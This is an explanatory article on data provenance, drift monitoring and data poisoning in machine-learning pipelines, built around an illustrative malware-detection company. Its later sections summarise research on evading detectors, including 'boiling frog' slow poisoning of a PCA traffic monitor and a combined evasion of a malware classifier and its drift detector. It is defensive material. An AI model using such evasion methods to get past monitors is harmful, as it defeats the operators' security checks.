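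Freshness checks measure how old the data is. The company might raise an alarm if a threat feed has sent nothing for two days, since a stalled feed would leave the training data outdated without producing any invalid values. Duplicate checks find repeated examples. Exact copies have the same hash, but changing one byte gives a file a new hash, so the NSA guidance also lists approximate matching and clustering for near-copies.

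An operator needs validation as well as signatures, as the example of the pizzeria's map supplier switching from miles to kilometres shows. If the supplier signs its records, the signatures stay valid after the switch, because the supplier did send these numbers and nobody altered them on the way. But if the pizzeria delivers only within six miles and its range check rejects any distance above 6, a five-mile trip now arrives as 8 and fails the check.

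A two-mile trip recorded in kilometres arrives as 3.2 and passes the range check, which catches only trips longer than 6 kilometres, or about 3.7 miles. If the pipeline drops only the rows that fail, the training data will contain short trips with inflated distances and no long trips. The pizzeria should also count the failures and stop the whole delivery of data when their number jumps.

A unit check would catch the short trips too. The pizzeria could require the supplier to state the unit in every record, but the supplier may forget to update that field. For a more independent check, the pizzeria could request the distances to twenty known addresses every morning. If all the values are suddenly 1.6 times as large, the unit has changed. Staff can then convert the affected values and store them as new entries linked to the signed originals.

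Fixed rules catch accidents better than attacks. A malware author can submit a poisoned file with a normal size and every field filled in correctly. Rules can also reject correct data when the environment changes. If the pizzeria starts delivering to an estate seven miles away, its range check will block the new distances until someone raises the limit. The record should include such rule changes, because an intruder who can widen a limit can let in bad data. Detecting less obvious changes in the data as a whole requires statistical tests.

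### Authentic data that is false

Data is authentic if it comes from the stated source and nobody has altered it since, but authentic data can still be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes this distinction for content credentials, where a valid signature does not certify that the signed statements are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that how much to trust the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

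A malware author might upload a program to the company as a customer and describe it as an accounting tool. The record will preserve this description perfectly, but the company can later verify only that this account made the claim. The entry should therefore attribute the description to the customer and keep it separate from the analyst's label.

Someone who steals a signing key, or tricks a device into using it, can make false data look authentic. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he put the picture into Nikon's own file format and exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode.

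Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke the certificates, which tie a signing key to its owner. The available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, and the C2PA specification makes this check optional for privacy reasons. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025 and report that months later, one Adobe tool still accepted the signature on a picture signed using a revoked certificate, while another company's tool rejected it.

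Golaszewski and colleagues found further weaknesses in the specification. They replaced the timestamp on a signed picture without invalidating the signature. They also changed the location in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone stores the location outside the protected part of the file. Some credentials also expire. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed the credential check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. An operator who keeps pictures for years should therefore check credentials on arrival and record the result.

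The NSA guidance recommends content credentials for tracking where data came from. Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the NSA, consider them promising but advise against relying on them yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence.

An append-only record limits the damage from a stolen key. If a thief takes the malware company's intake key on 10 June and the company notices on 1 July, everything signed with the key in between is suspect. The thief can also sign a new entry and backdate it to May, so an entry's date isn't reliable evidence of when it was signed. But if an outside auditor holds the record's final hash from 9 June, the company can show which entries existed before the theft.

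### Deletion and sources that change

Permanent records conflict with the need to delete data. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only signed database where feasible, but acknowledges that operators may need to remove old material. The law can also require deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances.

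The malware company can largely reconcile the two because its record contains hashes and its files are stored elsewhere. It can delete a customer's file and add a signed entry recording who deleted it and why. The old hash stays in place, so the company can still verify the rest of the record. Without such entries, staff might mistake an intruder's deletions for routine erasure.

A hash can still reveal short pieces of personal data. Someone who has the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. To prevent this, the company can combine the phone number with a long random value before hashing, store that value with the data, and later delete both. It is then practically impossible to recover the phone number from the remaining hash. Deletion also weakens security, because analysts cannot re-examine a deleted file that they later suspect was poisoned.

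A hash of an old version can't verify a price list that changes every week, but the publisher can sign each new version. An attacker could still replace the current list with last year's, which also has a valid signature. The publisher should include a date or version number in the signed part, and the operator's freshness check should reject anything older than the latest version received.

Few operators can count on such signatures for ordinary web pages. Operators can still save each version as a new entry and compare it with the last one, but a large change is weak evidence of tampering because, according to the NSA guidance, there is no realistic limit on how much a web page may change between versions.

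### How far operators use provenance, and what it costs

Security guidance treats provenance as a basic requirement. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, for instance, lists it among the controls for every phase from design to operation. But *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, declared their training datasets in their machine-readable descriptions.

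Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied more widely used models. They used a program to generate a bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, based on the model's published information. Of these bills, 39% contained information about datasets. Popular models may be better documented, but the two studies also collected their information differently.

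The bills scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and none scored above 69. Even these scores may overstate completeness, because every bill received 20 points for fields that mostly describe its own format. Almost all had something in the description field, but only 211, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description. None of the bills gave an intended use, but Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the program extracts information may affect which fields appear. They measured how well publishers document their models, but not how many organisations issue or check such bills.

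*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) studied whether programmers signed their changes to popular projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from April 2020 to December 2024. It found that signing was not well adopted, although adoption was higher in security projects. An operator who wants every analyst to sign labels may see similarly low adoption unless the labelling software handles the keys.

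The added computing time seems modest, though the evidence is thin. Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas made training less than 8% slower, mostly because writing the records took time. They call their performance tests preliminary, and both of their case studies adapted existing language models, so the figure may not hold for training a large model from scratch. Storage would cost the malware company little, since the hashes of all 120,000 files, at 32 bytes each, take up less than 4 megabytes. Managing keys and investigating failed checks would probably cost it more, but the Atlas tests did not measure staff time.

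## Measuring how the data has changed

A month of new files can pass every fixed rule and still differ, as a whole, from the files the model learned from. Operators use statistical tests to find such differences because models tend to lose accuracy as their training data gets older, at rates that vary widely.

### How quickly models lose accuracy

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four common types of model on 32 datasets of weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data, let a random amount of time pass, and divided the model's error on the new data by its error at the time of training:

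E(ΔT) = MSE(t₀ + ΔT) / MSE(t₀)

Here MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ the training date and ΔT the model's age, so a value of 2 means the error has doubled. Predictions got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, though this figure doesn't measure how much worse. The researchers had left out datasets with abrupt changes, so models aged even on data that looked steady. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate.

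Malware detectors can lose far more. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms. One widely used type of detector scored 97.5 on other apps from those two years, 59.5 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Over that last period it missed 64% of the malware on average, up from less than 2% at the start, though its performance partly recovered between 2019 and 2022. Few companies would leave a detector unchanged for eleven years, so these figures reflect neglect more than normal operation.

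Performance fell less in a model that was in actual use. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million patients on their risk of going to hospital or dying within 90 days, and some of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original model. The model's precision, the share of high-risk patients who died or went to hospital, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They found no significant decline before the pandemic.

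The published rates show where this loss came from. Precision depends on how many cases there are to find:

precision = (share of cases caught × share of patients who are cases) / share of patients flagged

With the 2016 figures, this gives 0.48 × 0.0376 / 0.10, or about 18%. With the 2020 figures, it gives 0.48 × 0.0297 / 0.10, or about 14%. The model caught about 48% of cases in both years, so nearly all of the decline came from cases becoming rarer. Staff who acted on the scores still had more false alarms.

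*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports a similar effect. Over a year, the denial rate fell from 45% to 33%, and a performance measure that depends on that rate fell from 0.881 to 0.777. A measure independent of the rate fell by only 0.035. Operators should therefore record how common the outcome is alongside any accuracy figure.

Some performance measures don't reveal a model's decay. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 became slightly better at ranking later patients by their chance of admission, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A model that overestimates every patient's chance of admission can still rank patients correctly, but it will predict that the hospital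 needs too many beds.

Other models decline little over time. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory use on 16 data series and found no general gradual decline, though some series had sudden bad weeks. The rate of decline also depends on the type of model. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared several models on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. Those that relied on fine, highly distinctive details were the most accurate at first and declined fastest. Operators therefore can't assume that their model will decline at the same rate as someone else's.

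### Comparing a new batch with an old one

Many monitors compare a batch of new inputs with *reference data*, a sample from a period when the model worked well. The *population stability index* (PSI) does this for one feature at a time. The operator divides the feature's range into bins and counts what share of the data falls into each. If pᵢ is the share of reference data in bin i and qᵢ the share of new data, then

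PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose the malware company sorts files into small, medium and large. In the reference data the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and in the new month they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Small files contribute (−0.1) · ln(0.8), or about 0.022, medium files contribute nothing, and large files contribute 0.1 · ln(1.5), or about 0.041. The index is the sum of these, about 0.063. No bin can contribute a negative amount, so a rise in one bin never cancels a fall in another.

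By a common rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 is small and one above 0.25 is large. The rule ignores the size of the samples. If nothing has changed, chance differences alone produce an average index of roughly

(B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

for B bins and samples of n and m files. With ten bins and 100 files in each sample, this is 0.18, which the rule would treat as a moderate change. With 10,000 files in each sample, it is 0.0018. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample and not in the other, so software usually adds a small constant to each share.

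The PSI is mathematically the same as *Jeffreys divergence*, which malware researchers use. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) computed it separately for malicious and harmless Android apps, comparing each year with 2013. The largest changes were in features describing the program structure of harmless apps. A drift alarm at an anti-malware company may therefore be due more to changes in ordinary software than to changes in malware.

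The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* needs no bins. For every value x, it compares the share of reference data at or below x, written F_old(x), with the same share of new data, and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

In the file-size example, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the reference data and 0.4, 0.7 and 1 for the new month, so D is 0.1. Two samples from the same source also differ a little by chance. At the 5% level, meaning that the test raises a false alarm in 5% of checks when nothing has changed, the limit is about

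1.36 · √((n + m) / (n · m))

With 100 files in each sample the limit is 0.19, so a gap of 0.1 would not count as drift. With 500 in each it is 0.086, and the same gap would. With 10,000 files a month, the test would detect a gap of 0.02, which may be too small to affect any verdict. (The limit is exact only for continuous values and large samples. For values sorted into a few groups, it is cautious.)

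Kamol and colleagues ran this test on every feature. The average gap for program-structure features rose from 0.0006 within the 2013 data to 0.14 in 2025.

Testing each feature separately can miss changes in how features combine. Imagine that large files used to make many network calls and small files few, and that this pattern then reverses. The distribution of file sizes stays the same, as does the distribution of network calls, so neither test reacts. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole files instead. It uses a similarity function k, which gives 1 for two identical files and approaches 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ drawn from the old data and y and y′ from the new,

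MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If pairs of old files have an average similarity of 0.6, pairs of new files also average 0.6, and pairs of one old and one new file average 0.5, the result is 0.2. To judge whether this result could be due to chance, the operator splits all the files at random into two groups and computes the value again, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the original value exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits. The computation grows with the square of the number of files, so operators often run the test on a sample.

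Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The company takes 5,000 reference files and 5,000 new ones, trains the classifier on most of them, and tests it on 1,000 that it held back. If the two sets are alike, the classifier is right about half the time, give or take three percentage points. An accuracy of 70% would be clear evidence of change, and the features the classifier relies on show where to look for the change. The company must first remove details that reveal a file's age, such as dates and software version numbers, or the classifier will use them to separate the sets perfectly without finding anything useful.

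### False alarms in large numbers

Suppose the company tests 200 features every month at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, it should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10

false alarms at each check, or 120 a year. When features are closely related, the average is still ten, but the alarms arrive in clusters, which makes them look more convincing.

A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at a level of 0.025%. The chance of any false alarm per check is then at most 5%. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 10,000 files in each sample, the limit rises from 0.019 to about 0.030, so the company loses little ability to detect changes. With a few hundred files, the stricter limit could make it miss changes that matter.

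The correction does not prevent alarms for real but unimportant changes, which are common with large samples. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies on monitoring, lists alert fatigue among the main problems that practitioners report. A company can also set a minimum size of change, such as a gap of 0.1, and ignore anything smaller even if it is statistically significant. Past months in which the model worked well are a good guide for setting that minimum.

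### Watching a stream

A monthly comparison can find a change weeks after it began. Stream methods update after every example. The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks how often the model is wrong. After i labelled examples, it computes the error rate pᵢ so far and that rate's standard deviation:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / i)

The method stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2 · s_min and signals drift when it reaches p_min + 3 · s_min.

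For instance, if a classifier has been wrong on 5% of 1,000 labelled files, the standard deviation of its error rate is about 0.7 percentage points. This puts DDM's warning level at about 6.4% and its drift level at about 7.1%. If the classifier starts getting 20% of files wrong, DDM warns after roughly 50 more files and declares drift after about 100, or about six days at 500 labelled files a month. DDM reacts more slowly after a long period with few errors, because the earlier results dominate the average. With 5,000 earlier files instead of 1,000, it would need about 210 new files to declare drift.

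DDM assumes that the labelled files are representative. If analysts mostly check files the classifier is uncertain about, the error rate among those files is high, and it jumps whenever the analysts change how they choose files. To use DDM, the company needs a small random sample of labelled files.

*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the slow average by forgetting old data. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It works on any stream of numbers between 0 and 1, so it can track errors or, without labels, a feature of the inputs. For each new value, it goes through these steps:

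1. Add the value to a window of recent values.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point, and compare the two averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than a limit ε at any split, report a change and drop the oldest values.
4. Repeat until no split exceeds its limit.

For parts of n₀ and n₁ values in a window of n, the limit is

ε = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2 · ln(4n / δ) )

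where δ is the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. With 1,000 values in each part and δ at 5%, ε is about 0.11. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 20% exceeds it, but a rise to 12% does not. Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a more sensitive limit that takes the spread of the values into account. The window grows while the data is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to guess in advance how much history to keep.

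### Scoring single files

Batch tests can show that this month's files are unusual, but not which ones an analyst should open. *CADE*, a detector built for security data, scores each file individually. It first trains a neural network to compress each file's features into a short list of numbers. The network learns to produce similar lists for files of the same class and different lists for files of different classes, and to rebuild the original features from each list.

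CADE then computes the centre of each class and how far files lie from it. Write dᵢ for the new file's distance from the centre of class i, dᵢⱼ for the distance of training file j, and mᵢ for the median of those training distances. The file's score for that class is

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − mᵢ| / (b · median |dᵢⱼ − mᵢ|)

The constant b, usually 1.4826, makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The file's overall score is the lowest of its class scores, so it counts as drifting only if it fits no class. Haque and colleagues use a limit of 3.5.

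A file at distance 4 from the harmless centre, where the median is 2 and the denominator 0.4, scores 5 for that class. If it scores 6 for the malicious class, its overall score is the lower of the two, 5, and CADE flags it because that is above the limit of 3.5. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) print a different denominator in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, b times the median distance itself. With that denominator, the same file scores about 0.7 for the harmless class, so the limit of 3.5 would not apply.

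*Transcendent* compares a new file with the training files by rank. It uses a measure of how similar a file is to a class. Yang and colleagues take the distance from the boundary that separates harmful from harmless files, counting files on the wrong side as negative. The *p-value* of a new file s for class i is the share of the class's own files that fit the class no better than s does:

pᵢ(s) = (number of files in class i with similarity ≤ that of s) / (number of files in class i)

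*Credibility* is the p-value for the class the model predicted. *Confidence* is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. Suppose the classifier calls a file harmful, but only 30 of 1,000 harmful training files fit that class at least as badly, so its credibility is 0.03. If its p-value for the harmless class is 0.01, its confidence is 0.99. The file isn't a typical harmless program, but it isn't typical malware either. Multiplying credibility by confidence gives about 0.03, and a low product marks the file as drifted.

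An operator can withhold the model's verdict on drifted files or send the most drifted ones to analysts. In most of their experiments, Yang and colleagues assume that analysts inspect the top 500 files, the same number that the illustrative company can inspect each month. The ranking helps only if the files that look unusual are also the ones the classifier gets wrong. An attacker can try to make malware look ordinary to both the ranking method and the classifier.

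Haque and colleagues found that the apps CADE flagged lay farther from the class centres than the others, but this follows from CADE's rule, which is to flag distant apps. In a harder test, Kamol and colleagues used CADE to adapt a malware detector over time, with a limit of 400 labelled apps. Using features from the apps' code and settings, the detector scored 92 out of 100 on apps from 2014, 52 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 21 on later ones. A method by Yizheng Chen and colleagues scored 96, 87 and 71 with the same limit. Distance from old class centres seems to become a poor guide once the data has changed enough, although the comparison does not isolate the cause.

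### Alarms without losses, and losses without alarms

Inputs can shift without harming a model. If a pizzeria gets more orders from streets where its delivery estimates are already good, the distribution of delivery distances shifts, but the estimates become more accurate on average. Vela and colleagues found models of weather and patient waiting times that stayed accurate for years despite visible drift in the data. They concluded that drift alone should not trigger retraining.

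The size of a shift in the data is also a poor predictor of how much a model's performance will drop. Leest and colleagues monitored the music service's subscriber model in a simulated case. In week 6, a failed database connection left a large share of users without profile data, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little. A wrongly converted payment category harmed the predictions more. In the Veterans Health Administration study, 19 variables had shifted markedly between 2016 and 2020. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without them, its performance declined at least as much.

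The opposite error, missing a harmful change, is more dangerous. Suppose half of all files use a certain compression tool, and 10% of those files are malicious. A classifier that passes them all is wrong about 10% of them. Malware authors then adopt the tool while developers of harmless programs stop using it, so that half of all files still use it but 40% of those are malicious. The classifier is now wrong about 40% of them. If the files' other features also keep their distribution, P(X) is the same as before and only P(Y | X) has changed. The PSI is then zero, and any other test that uses only the inputs will also miss the change.

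Something like this may have happened to a model in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), which predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. When the test period moved forward by a month, the model's precision fell sharply. Neither the PSI nor the share of missing values explained the drop.

### Estimating accuracy before the labels arrive

Concept drift can be detected directly only from labels, so detection has to wait until they arrive. In Leest and colleagues' music example, the service learns whether a subscriber has left only after 37 days, so an error-based detector such as DDM cannot raise an alarm in the first five weeks of a fault. The first labels to arrive can also be unrepresentative. Among recent loans, for example, a lender knows the outcomes only of those that customers repaid or defaulted on early, which may differ from the rest.

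Meanwhile, an operator can estimate accuracy from old labelled data. *Importance weighting* counts an old example more heavily if inputs like it have become more common. With cᵢ equal to 1 if the model was right about old example i and 0 if it was wrong,

estimated accuracy = Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose the pizzeria's estimates used to be right for 95% of short trips and 70% of long ones. Four trips in five were short, so overall accuracy was 90%. If half the trips are now long, each old short trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 and each old long trip gets 0.5/0.2, which lowers the estimated accuracy to 82.5%. When there are too many features to calculate weights from counts like these, the classifier that separates old data from new can supply them. If it was trained on equal amounts of both and assigns an old example a probability g of being new, that example's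 weight is g / (1 − g).

This works only if P(Y | X) has stayed the same and the old data includes inputs like the new ones. A lower speed limit would change P(Y | X) and make the estimate wrong, and no weighting can help if the pizzeria has never delivered to distant streets. *Optimal transport* instead assumes that each new input can be matched to an old labelled one, and carries over the label. This suits a fault that changes the recorded values but not the customers.

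Leest and colleagues compared the two methods on the music data, using the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. They made users less active, simulated a database fault that set half the users' activity to zero, and then combined both changes. The table gives the average error of each estimate, and the "No change" column shows the error from assuming that the old score still holds.

| What changed | No change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
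|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was more accurate than assuming no change only where its own assumption was true, and neither was more accurate when both changes occurred. Leest and colleagues therefore recreate the known faults in the old labelled data and then reweight it. With missing values added to the music data, this reduced the average error to 0.07, against 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.11 for assuming no change. The researchers had added the faults themselves and specified which ones were present when applying the method, so a real incident would be harder. In a simulated run of twelve weeks, the combined estimate missed a sharp loss in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

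This kind of estimate can help an operator decide whether to investigate, but it cannot replace a random sample of new inputs that people label quickly. For the malware company, labeling 100 random files each month would take one analyst little more than a day.

### Which old data to compare with

Every test in this section depends on the reference data. A fixed reference, such as the month before the model's release, shows how much the data has changed in total, but after a permanent change the test raises the same alarm every month. With a moving reference, such as the previous month, the test stops flagging old changes but can miss slow ones.

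Suppose 20% of files have a certain feature and the share grows by one percentage point a month. From one month to the next, the PSI is about 0.0006, and with 10,000 files a month the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 0.01 stays under the limit. After two years the share is 44%, and the PSI against the original month is about 0.27, which is large by the rule of thumb. A monitor with only a moving reference would have raised no alert in that time, and a patient attacker can exploit this.

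The choice between a fixed and a moving reference also matters when a change reverses. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, one machine's workload changed drastically and later went back to its earlier pattern. A fixed reference would show one departure and then a return to normal, while a moving reference would show the return as a second change, even though the original model suits the data again.

Seasonal changes can be handled by also comparing data with the same period a year earlier. Comparing this December with last December, for example, keeps a monitor from raising an alarm over changes that happen every Christmas. Vela and colleagues saw model errors rise and fall over the year even for flight delays, where the raw data had shown no obvious seasonal pattern.

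The malware company can use two references. It can judge whether the current classifier still suits its inputs by comparing them with held-back files from the period that classifier learned from, replacing these files at each update. It can also keep a permanent sample from a period that analysts have checked carefully. Without that sample, each monthly update would reset the comparison, and the slow change from 20% to 44% could again go unnoticed.

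### Adding knowledge of the system

The statistics alone may not show whether people have changed or the data is faulty, as with the music service's unmatched listening records. The review by Leest, Raibulet and colleagues adds a third possibility, a temporary and harmless shift. For example, page visits by younger users may drop because a shop is running a campaign aimed at older customers. The operator can tell these causes apart by checking the campaign calendar, error logs and the age of the stored data.

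*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) offers some evidence that such operational signals are useful. The study followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation after their release. Missing inputs and late data gave early signs of trouble, before the outcomes needed to measure accuracy were available. Changes in how staff collected and delivered data were also more strongly associated with declining performance than changes in the patients were. The study cannot show that the delays caused the decline, because it covered only four systems from one organisation and included no experiment.

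Collecting this knowledge takes work because, according to Leest and colleagues' review, companies often keep it in chat messages and personal notes, where the engineer who receives an alarm may never find it. The malware company already has some of it, because its signed records include the version of the software that produced each file's features.

Suppose the average number of system calls per file jumps in June. The company can split the June files by software version. If only files processed by a new version show the jump, staff can run that version on some original files from May. If the May numbers jump too, the software caused the change, and the company should recompute the features. If the May numbers stay the same, the files themselves have changed. Staff can then check whether the jump comes from all customers or from one new threat feed, and have analysts label a random sample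 of files from the sources that show it.

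## Telling natural change from an attack

Once the malware-detection company has traced a jump in its data to one new threat feed, it still has to decide whether someone caused the jump on purpose. The classifier should learn from the files if they are a genuine sample of new software, but not if an attacker manipulated the sample.

The NSA guidance gives the rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while changes that are abrupt and dramatic in one or more respects are more likely to be an attack. The agencies reason that attackers often want to change a model's behaviour quickly and substantially, which causes sudden changes in its inputs or outputs.

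Some known attacks fit the rule. The spammers who targeted Gmail reported masses of messages at once, and the ransomware variants that McAfee noticed arrived within a short time. But sudden attacks are easier to notice than slow ones, so they are probably overrepresented among the known cases. An attacker who knows that operators treat gradual change as harmless has a good reason to attack slowly.

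### Staying under the alarm limit

Suppose the malware company tracks the average file size and raises an alarm when it moves by more than 0.2 standard deviations from one month to the next. An attacker who moves the average by 0.1 a month never sets off the alarm. After a year the average has moved by 1.2, six times the monthly limit.

The company has enough data to detect each step. With 10,000 files a month, chance alone typically makes two monthly averages differ by about √(2/10,000), or 0.014 standard deviations, and a step of 0.1 is about seven times as large. The alarm doesn't go off because the company chose a limit that small changes don't reach.

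A fixed reference would trigger an alarm in the third month, when the total shift reaches 0.3, but a natural trend of the same speed would trigger it too. The alarm therefore helps the company notice a slow attack, but not tell it apart from natural change.

The effort a slow attack takes depends on how quickly the model forgets old data. Take a simple anomaly detector that flags any point farther than a distance θ from the average of its training data and learns from every point it does not flag. An attacker submits points just inside the limit, always on the same side. If the detector starts with n points and never forgets any, k such points move the average by about

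θ · ln((n + k) / n)

With 1,000 points at the start, an attacker needs about 19,000 submissions to move the average by 3θ, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If each new point instead replaces a randomly chosen old one, the average moves by about θ/1,000 every time, so 3,000 submissions are enough. Both figures assume that nobody else submits anything. Discarding old data lets the detector follow real changes sooner, but it also reduces the number of submissions an attack needs.

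*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) measured how strong a steadily growing drift must be before detectors notice it. In four test environments, the share of runs with an alarm followed an S-shaped curve for every detector, staying low for weak drift and then rising steeply. The strength of drift at which the curve rose differed between detectors.

In one environment, a simulated walking robot, the paper had to correct the results for false alarms:

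corrected rate = max(0, (raw rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate))

For example, a detector that fires in 30% of runs with almost no drift and in 44% of runs with drift has a corrected detection rate of 20%. Without the correction, an operator could mistake frequent false alarms for sensitivity to drift.

An alarm can also come too late. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a drift strength of 0.05 made the control program fail within 25 steps, and no detector fired.

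### Boiling-frog poisoning

Researchers call the slow attack "boiling frog", after the folktale that a frog will stay in water that heats up gradually. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested it on traffic data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites. The attacker wants to send enough traffic through the network to overwhelm a target without alerting the network's monitor.

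The monitor uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. The researchers had traffic volumes for 54 links, averaged over five-minute intervals, which gives 2,016 measurements a week. Normal traffic varied mostly along four directions. The monitor subtracts the part of each measurement that these four directions explain, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large:

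‖measurement − explained part‖² > limit

Before the flood, the attacker adds useless traffic, called *chaff*, along the route the flood will take. In the more effective version, the attacker adds the most chaff when traffic is already heavy. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, so the directions the monitor learns tilt towards that route. When the flood comes, the monitor treats more of it as normal variation.

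Without chaff, the monitor missed 4% of the floods. A week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. In the boiling-frog version, the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week for three weeks and then had a 50% chance of evading the monitor.

*Antidote* (2009), a longer paper by the same team, explains how the slow attack exploits retraining. Each week the monitor learns from the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged. If a little chaff passes in the first week, the monitor lets somewhat more through in the second. The attacker can reach miss rates as high as with the faster attacks while adding far less chaff, but needs more time. An operator who followed the agencies' rule would probably mistake the growing traffic for drift.

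Slow poisoning works better in some settings than in others. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on attack detectors for industrial plants, using data from a water-treatment testbed. The detectors kept retraining on recent data. The paper used search algorithms to look for a series of poisoned readings that would let a later attack pass without raising an alert or causing false alarms on valid data. The search succeeded for only four of ten attacks.

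The paper's conclusion that attackers cannot easily manipulate such detectors goes a little far, since four attacks succeeded and a failed search does not prove that no poisoning would work. Still, the difference from Abilene has a plausible explanation. A network attacker can simply send more traffic, but many industrial detectors model several physically linked readings together, so an attacker who falsifies a tank's water level may also have to falsify the flow through its pipes.

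Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a device, may be especially exposed. The signals change naturally with medication, disease, time of day and the condition of the electrodes, so the software often needs recalibrating. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, warn that operators may mistake a slow attack for this natural variation. They also say that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish the two, but their paper is a review and does not test this claim.

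### Sudden changes without an attacker

Natural changes can be abrupt too. Two of the agencies' examples of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres and a company merger, can change the data overnight. *Antidote* cites earlier research in which routing outages distorted the same kind of network monitor without any attack.

Treating every sudden change as an attack would stop updates when the model most needs them. It would also help attackers hide poisoned data, because a batch that arrives during a merger or a pandemic would be one of many unusual batches.

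### Attacking a classifier and its drift detector together

If a company sends its most drifted files to analysts, an attacker has to get a malicious file classified as harmless and keep it off the analysts' list. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues reported attacks that had to do both.

The files were Windows programs from BODMAS and Android apps from a collection called AndroZoo. A neural network classified them, and CADE or Transcendent ranked them for the analysts. The analysts usually examined the top 500 of 6,212 new files from BODMAS or 4,103 from AndroZoo.

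The attacker knew 10% of the malicious and 10% of the harmless files in the company's first training set. The researchers used these files to train stand-ins for the company's models and search for one change that would disguise many malicious programs. To keep the programs working, they allowed the attacker to add to a file but not to remove anything from it. Only 17 of the 2,381 BODMAS features were safe to alter in this way. The researchers did not restrict the AndroZoo features in this way but limited how many the attacker could change at once.

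Against the classifier alone, larger changes worked better. With the BODMAS features scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of up to 0.25 per feature disguised 78% of the malware, and a change of up to 0.75 disguised all of it. (These figures are for a change computed on a stand-in classifier.)

When CADE also ranked the files, making an already large change even larger could make the attack less successful. Very large feature values form a pattern that was absent from the training data of CADE's network, so the network places the file far from the centre of the harmless class. The classifier still labels the file harmless, but CADE's ranking now leads an analyst to open it.

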